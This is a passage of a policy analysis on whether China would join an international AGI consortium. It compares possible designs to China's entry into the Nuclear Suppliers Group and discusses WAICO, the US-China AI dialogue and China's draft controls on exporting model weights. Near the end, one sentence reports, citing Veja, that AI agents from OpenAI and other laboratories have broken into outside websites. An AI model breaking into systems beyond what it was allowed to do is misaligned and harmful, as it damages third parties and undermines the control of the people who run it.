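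The agreement commits members to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", almost the same wording China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used in 2022 to describe how the UN should handle peaceful uses of technology. WAICO is thus a partial version, for AI, of the universal regime China proposed then. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to a call from the Global South, the developing countries whose votes China had sought for its UN resolutions. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the launch and told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

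WAICO shows what sort of body China prefers when it can choose. China is a founder and the host, and the organisation's purposes refer to the whole world. Xi took the same line at the conference, saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But WAICO cannot give China the access to advanced chip technology that it lacks. None of the founders named by Xinhua is among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco declaration, a group that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply much of that technology.

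### The dialogue with Washington

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange by November, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported.

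Describing the plan on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The plan is to exchange information, and neither government has offered to limit what its companies build.

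Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he also said that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, and that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi asked that the two countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the specific commitment on military decisions comes from Bessent.

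Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel in the days after the meeting. It is unclear whether they have held a separate session of the dialogue this month. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

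### China as a supplier of AI

China was exporting reactors when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but it mainly wanted to buy the kinds of technology that Wassenaar covers. In AI, it is now both an exporter and a buyer. Chinese companies still want foreign chips and chip-making machines, but their own models are good enough for the Chinese government to consider restricting exports of them.

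The draft export list that two Chinese ministries published on 16 October 2026 would cover the most capable large models. National Law Review (2026) explains that a large model would come under the restrictions if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on specified public evaluations at the time of export.

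An exporter would need a licence to send such a model's weights, source code or other core technology abroad. Foreign customers could still use the model over the internet without a licence. A German bank, for example, could send questions to a model hosted in China, but installing the weights on the bank's servers in Frankfurt would require a licence. China would also ban some exports outright, such as high-performance agents meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

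The rules would not apply to technology that is already public. Developers who want to publish a restricted model's weights for the first time or do joint research with overseas resources may be able to get an automatic licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November and have not settled the final scope, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

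If China adopts the proposal to require licences for its own model weights, it could hardly object to an AGI consortium by arguing that withholding weights is wrong in itself. It could still object, as it does with the export control regimes, to who decides, on what grounds, and whether China has any part in the decision. As a supplier, China would also have something to offer a consortium and some reason to want common rules, much as it had in the nuclear trade. How strong that reason is depends on whether Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier.

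### The NSG factors applied to each design

The table below applies the five factors behind China's entry into the NSG to each design. The evidence that the first four influenced Beijing is partly circumstantial, so the table shows how closely each design resembles the NSG and does not predict a decision.

| Factor | Closed project | Open-entry project | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised status for China | None | None, unless the founders grant it | Yes, as a founder |
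| Rules fall mainly on others | No, largely on China | No, China would have to give up independent frontier work | Partly, since every founder accepts limits |
| Commercial benefit | None | Potentially large, if members get chips and model access | Possible, through shared benefits or looser controls |
| A vote on the rules | None | A minority share under Forethought's voting plan | Yes, and perhaps a veto |
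| Members that want China in | No | Doubtful | Needed from the start, and now doubtful |
| Nearest precedent | CoCom and the recent coalition chip controls | Wassenaar | NSG |

The **closed project** has none of the five factors, and it would be stricter than Wassenaar for a Chinese buyer. A buyer refused by one Wassenaar member can try another, but a consortium with a monopoly would be the only seller. If its members also held the model weights jointly, one government might need the others' agreement to release them, which would bring back something like CoCom's veto.

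The ban on training outside the project would go beyond anything in CoCom, whose members refused to sell China computers but did not claim a right to stop it from building its own. The founders of a closed AGI project could not make China obey a moratorium it had not signed, so they would have to deny it chips or threaten it. Beijing would probably reject such a monopoly, as it rejected the superpowers' nuclear monopoly in 1964.

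Forethought's reason for choosing Intelsat, that people will use AGI mainly for commerce, would make a closed project harder to defend to China, because withholding AGI would affect Chinese hospitals and factories as well as the army. China's argument about peaceful uses would apply more naturally to AGI than to missiles. The founders could reply that a system able to run a factory may also be able to design weapons or attack networks, and that they cannot share one ability without the other. That argument is reasonable, but Beijing would hear it from the governments that already use it to justify chip controls.

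An open-entry project would improve on this, though less than its designers might expect. Wassenaar is formally open too, yet China has had good reason to expect a refusal, especially since the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) did not admit it. Chinese officials would want to know who decides on admission before they gave much weight to the published conditions. Those deciding might include Japan or India, both of which signed the San Francisco declaration.

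Members of an AGI consortium could expect a share of its profits, access to its models and perhaps relief from chip controls, a much larger potential reward than Wassenaar's. China applied to join the MTCR when it could hope for satellite launches in return, so a good enough offer might interest it again.

Joining would also require a bigger concession than joining the NSG, for which China was supposed to give up new reactor deals with Pakistan. Under a ban like Forethought's, a new member would have to close its own frontier projects or merge them into one where the United States held 52 percent of the votes. The other members combined could not outvote the United States on decisions made by simple majority. China's vote would matter more if important decisions needed two-thirds, because any group with more than a third of the votes could block them. Even then, China would be entrusting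 a technology it considers vital to an institution that others had designed. An open-entry project with these terms would look more like Wassenaar than the NSG, since others would make the rules and decide whether to admit China. Its larger benefits could make it more like the NSG if the founders also offered China real influence.

A joint project with China as a founder would most resemble the NSG. China would help write the rules, and the founding agreement would recognise it as a state whose consent mattered. The comparison fits better if the project is an agreement on restraint than if it is a shared laboratory, because NSG members keep their own nuclear industries and accept common limits on what they do with them. Under a cap on computing power, China and the United States would likewise keep their own AI companies.

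NSG members could not stop the disputed sale of reactors to Pakistan, which is also a warning to China's partners. Unlike a reactor, which takes years to build in plain view, model weights can be copied quickly and in secret, and a government that trained a forbidden model might gain an advantage before anyone noticed. Founders would therefore want much stronger verification than the NSG has, from Washington as well as Beijing.

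A joint project might put China in an awkward position with the developing countries that supported its UN resolutions. An agreement in which two or three powers limited AI for everyone else would draw the same complaint China makes about the regimes, and Guterres's remark about a handful of countries would apply to China too. Beijing's opposition to India's entry into the NSG suggests that it could tolerate such criticism.

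### How far the comparison holds

AI has no equivalent of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which had already given China a privileged status when it joined the NSG. An AGI consortium could offer no such assurance, which seriously weakens the comparison with the NSG, especially for an open-entry project. Founders could write a recognised status into their agreement, but they would have to decide which countries qualify. The NPT used past nuclear tests as its criterion, and an AI rule might recognise every country able to train a model above some level of computing power. Countries could agree on such a rule more easily while China is close enough to the frontier to qualify.

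China could still participate without a treaty, because status is only one of the five factors. The bilateral dialogue already gives China limited recognition. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of how China and the United States should get along "as two major countries", according to The Straits Times, and they are negotiating on AI as equals. But an informal relationship between two presidents is much less secure than a treaty, and the next American president could abandon it.

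Pooling a capability also differs from controlling exports. Under an export control regime, a government agrees to refuse certain sales. To join a shared AGI laboratory, it would have to hand over its best researchers, chips and models, and trust its partners not to keep the results for themselves. China's record in the NSG does not show that it would do this. This is a strong reason not to use the NSG to predict how China would respond to MAGIC, but a weaker reason not to use it to predict China's response to an agreement on restraint.

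Even restraint would require inspections. A cap on computing power would mean checking Chinese data centres, perhaps including military ones, whereas the NSG did not demand inspections of China's military plants. China's rules on technology exports might also complicate participation. Chinese researchers would probably need a licence under the October proposal to send restricted weights to a shared laboratory abroad, though the planned exemption for joint research might cover them.

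When China joined the NSG in 2004, its relations with the United States were friendlier than they are now, but not especially trusting. Washington encouraged China to join, yet it had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities only a month before the NSG admitted China. Today the United States restricts chip sales to China and organises coalitions around the AI supply chain, a change that probably matters most for the consent of other members. The NSG's origins are stronger evidence that countries can cooperate on export controls without friendly relations, because India's nuclear test brought the United States and the Soviet Union together during the Cold War.

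The United States and China may be starting to face a shared danger from AI. Veja reports that both governments worry about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and that AI agents from OpenAI and other laboratories have broken into outside websites. Such incidents could prompt joint controls on AI, as India's nuclear test did on nuclear exports. So far they have led to a channel for communicating about incidents but no limits, and the American president has publicly rejected international regulation. For now, Washington is at least as much an obstacle to a joint project as Beijing.

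Beijing might refuse even a generous offer. Its distrust has grown since the MTCR turned it down, and Zhang and Liu both argue that American pressure has made China more self-reliant. China could also wait and hope to copy or match a consortium's models, as it already copies useful parts of the Wassenaar lists without being a member. Its rival organisation in Shanghai would lose some of its purpose if China joined an American-led project. An open-entry project therefore has strong reasons to expect a refusal, at least at first.

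The offer would still be worth making if the founders were prepared for China to accept it. A refusal would weaken the charge that they had excluded China, particularly among countries in neither camp. Before China applied to join the NSG, its diplomats asked how the group would treat existing contracts, which suggests that practical questions are a sign of serious interest. If Chinese officials asked a consortium how it would treat models already in training, that would be better evidence of serious interest than a speech about the common future of humanity.

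### Terms that would change Beijing's view

An open-entry project would benefit most from changing its admission procedure. If one member can keep out an applicant that meets every published condition, as Turkey has done to Cyprus in Wassenaar, then China has little reason to apply. Founders could instead admit any country that an agreed body certified as meeting the conditions, or let a large majority of members decide. They would lose some control over who joined, which many of them would find hard to accept in China's case.

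The next issue is China's voting power as a member. A general veto would frighten the other members, because China could block safety rules as easily as unfair ones. A narrower veto might be acceptable, covering changes to the founding agreement, the use of the project's models against a member, and new restrictions on members' access. It would give China some protection against the outcome it probably fears most, that it gives up its own projects and the majority later cuts it off.

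As another concession, an AGI agreement could follow the NSG's grandfather clause for existing contracts and let members keep the models they had already trained and finish the training runs they had declared. The dispute over China's later reactor sales shows why all members should have a complete written list of these models and runs.

For countries outside the project, access matters more than votes. Founders could keep the weights secret and still sell the use of their models to Chinese companies and hospitals, with checks against dangerous uses. China's October proposal also distinguishes using a model from possessing it, so Beijing would find this arrangement harder to reject in principle. But Chinese customers would still depend on a service that the founders could switch off. Li Zheng warned of a similar dependence when he wrote that China must avoid having others set the price of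 its participation. Guaranteeing supply and publishing the grounds for suspending it would partly address that concern.

Neutral wording would help less, because Beijing also looks at what the members do. Neither Wassenaar's pledge nor the lack of any mention of China in the San Francisco declaration has persuaded it. A consortium that promised not to target anyone while its members tightened chip controls on China would have the same problem. Linking entry to a schedule for easing those controls would be more convincing, though the United States would give up its main source of leverage.

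Taiwan may be the hardest question. Taiwanese factories make many of the world's most advanced chips, so a consortium would want Taiwan's cooperation. Beijing objected when Taiwan merely sent representatives to the first Pax Silica summit, and it would almost certainly refuse to join a project that admitted Taiwan as a state. Founders could sign commercial contracts with Taiwanese companies without making the government a member. That would remove one Chinese objection, but Taipei might reasonably ask why it should supply chips for a project in which Beijing had a vote and it did not.
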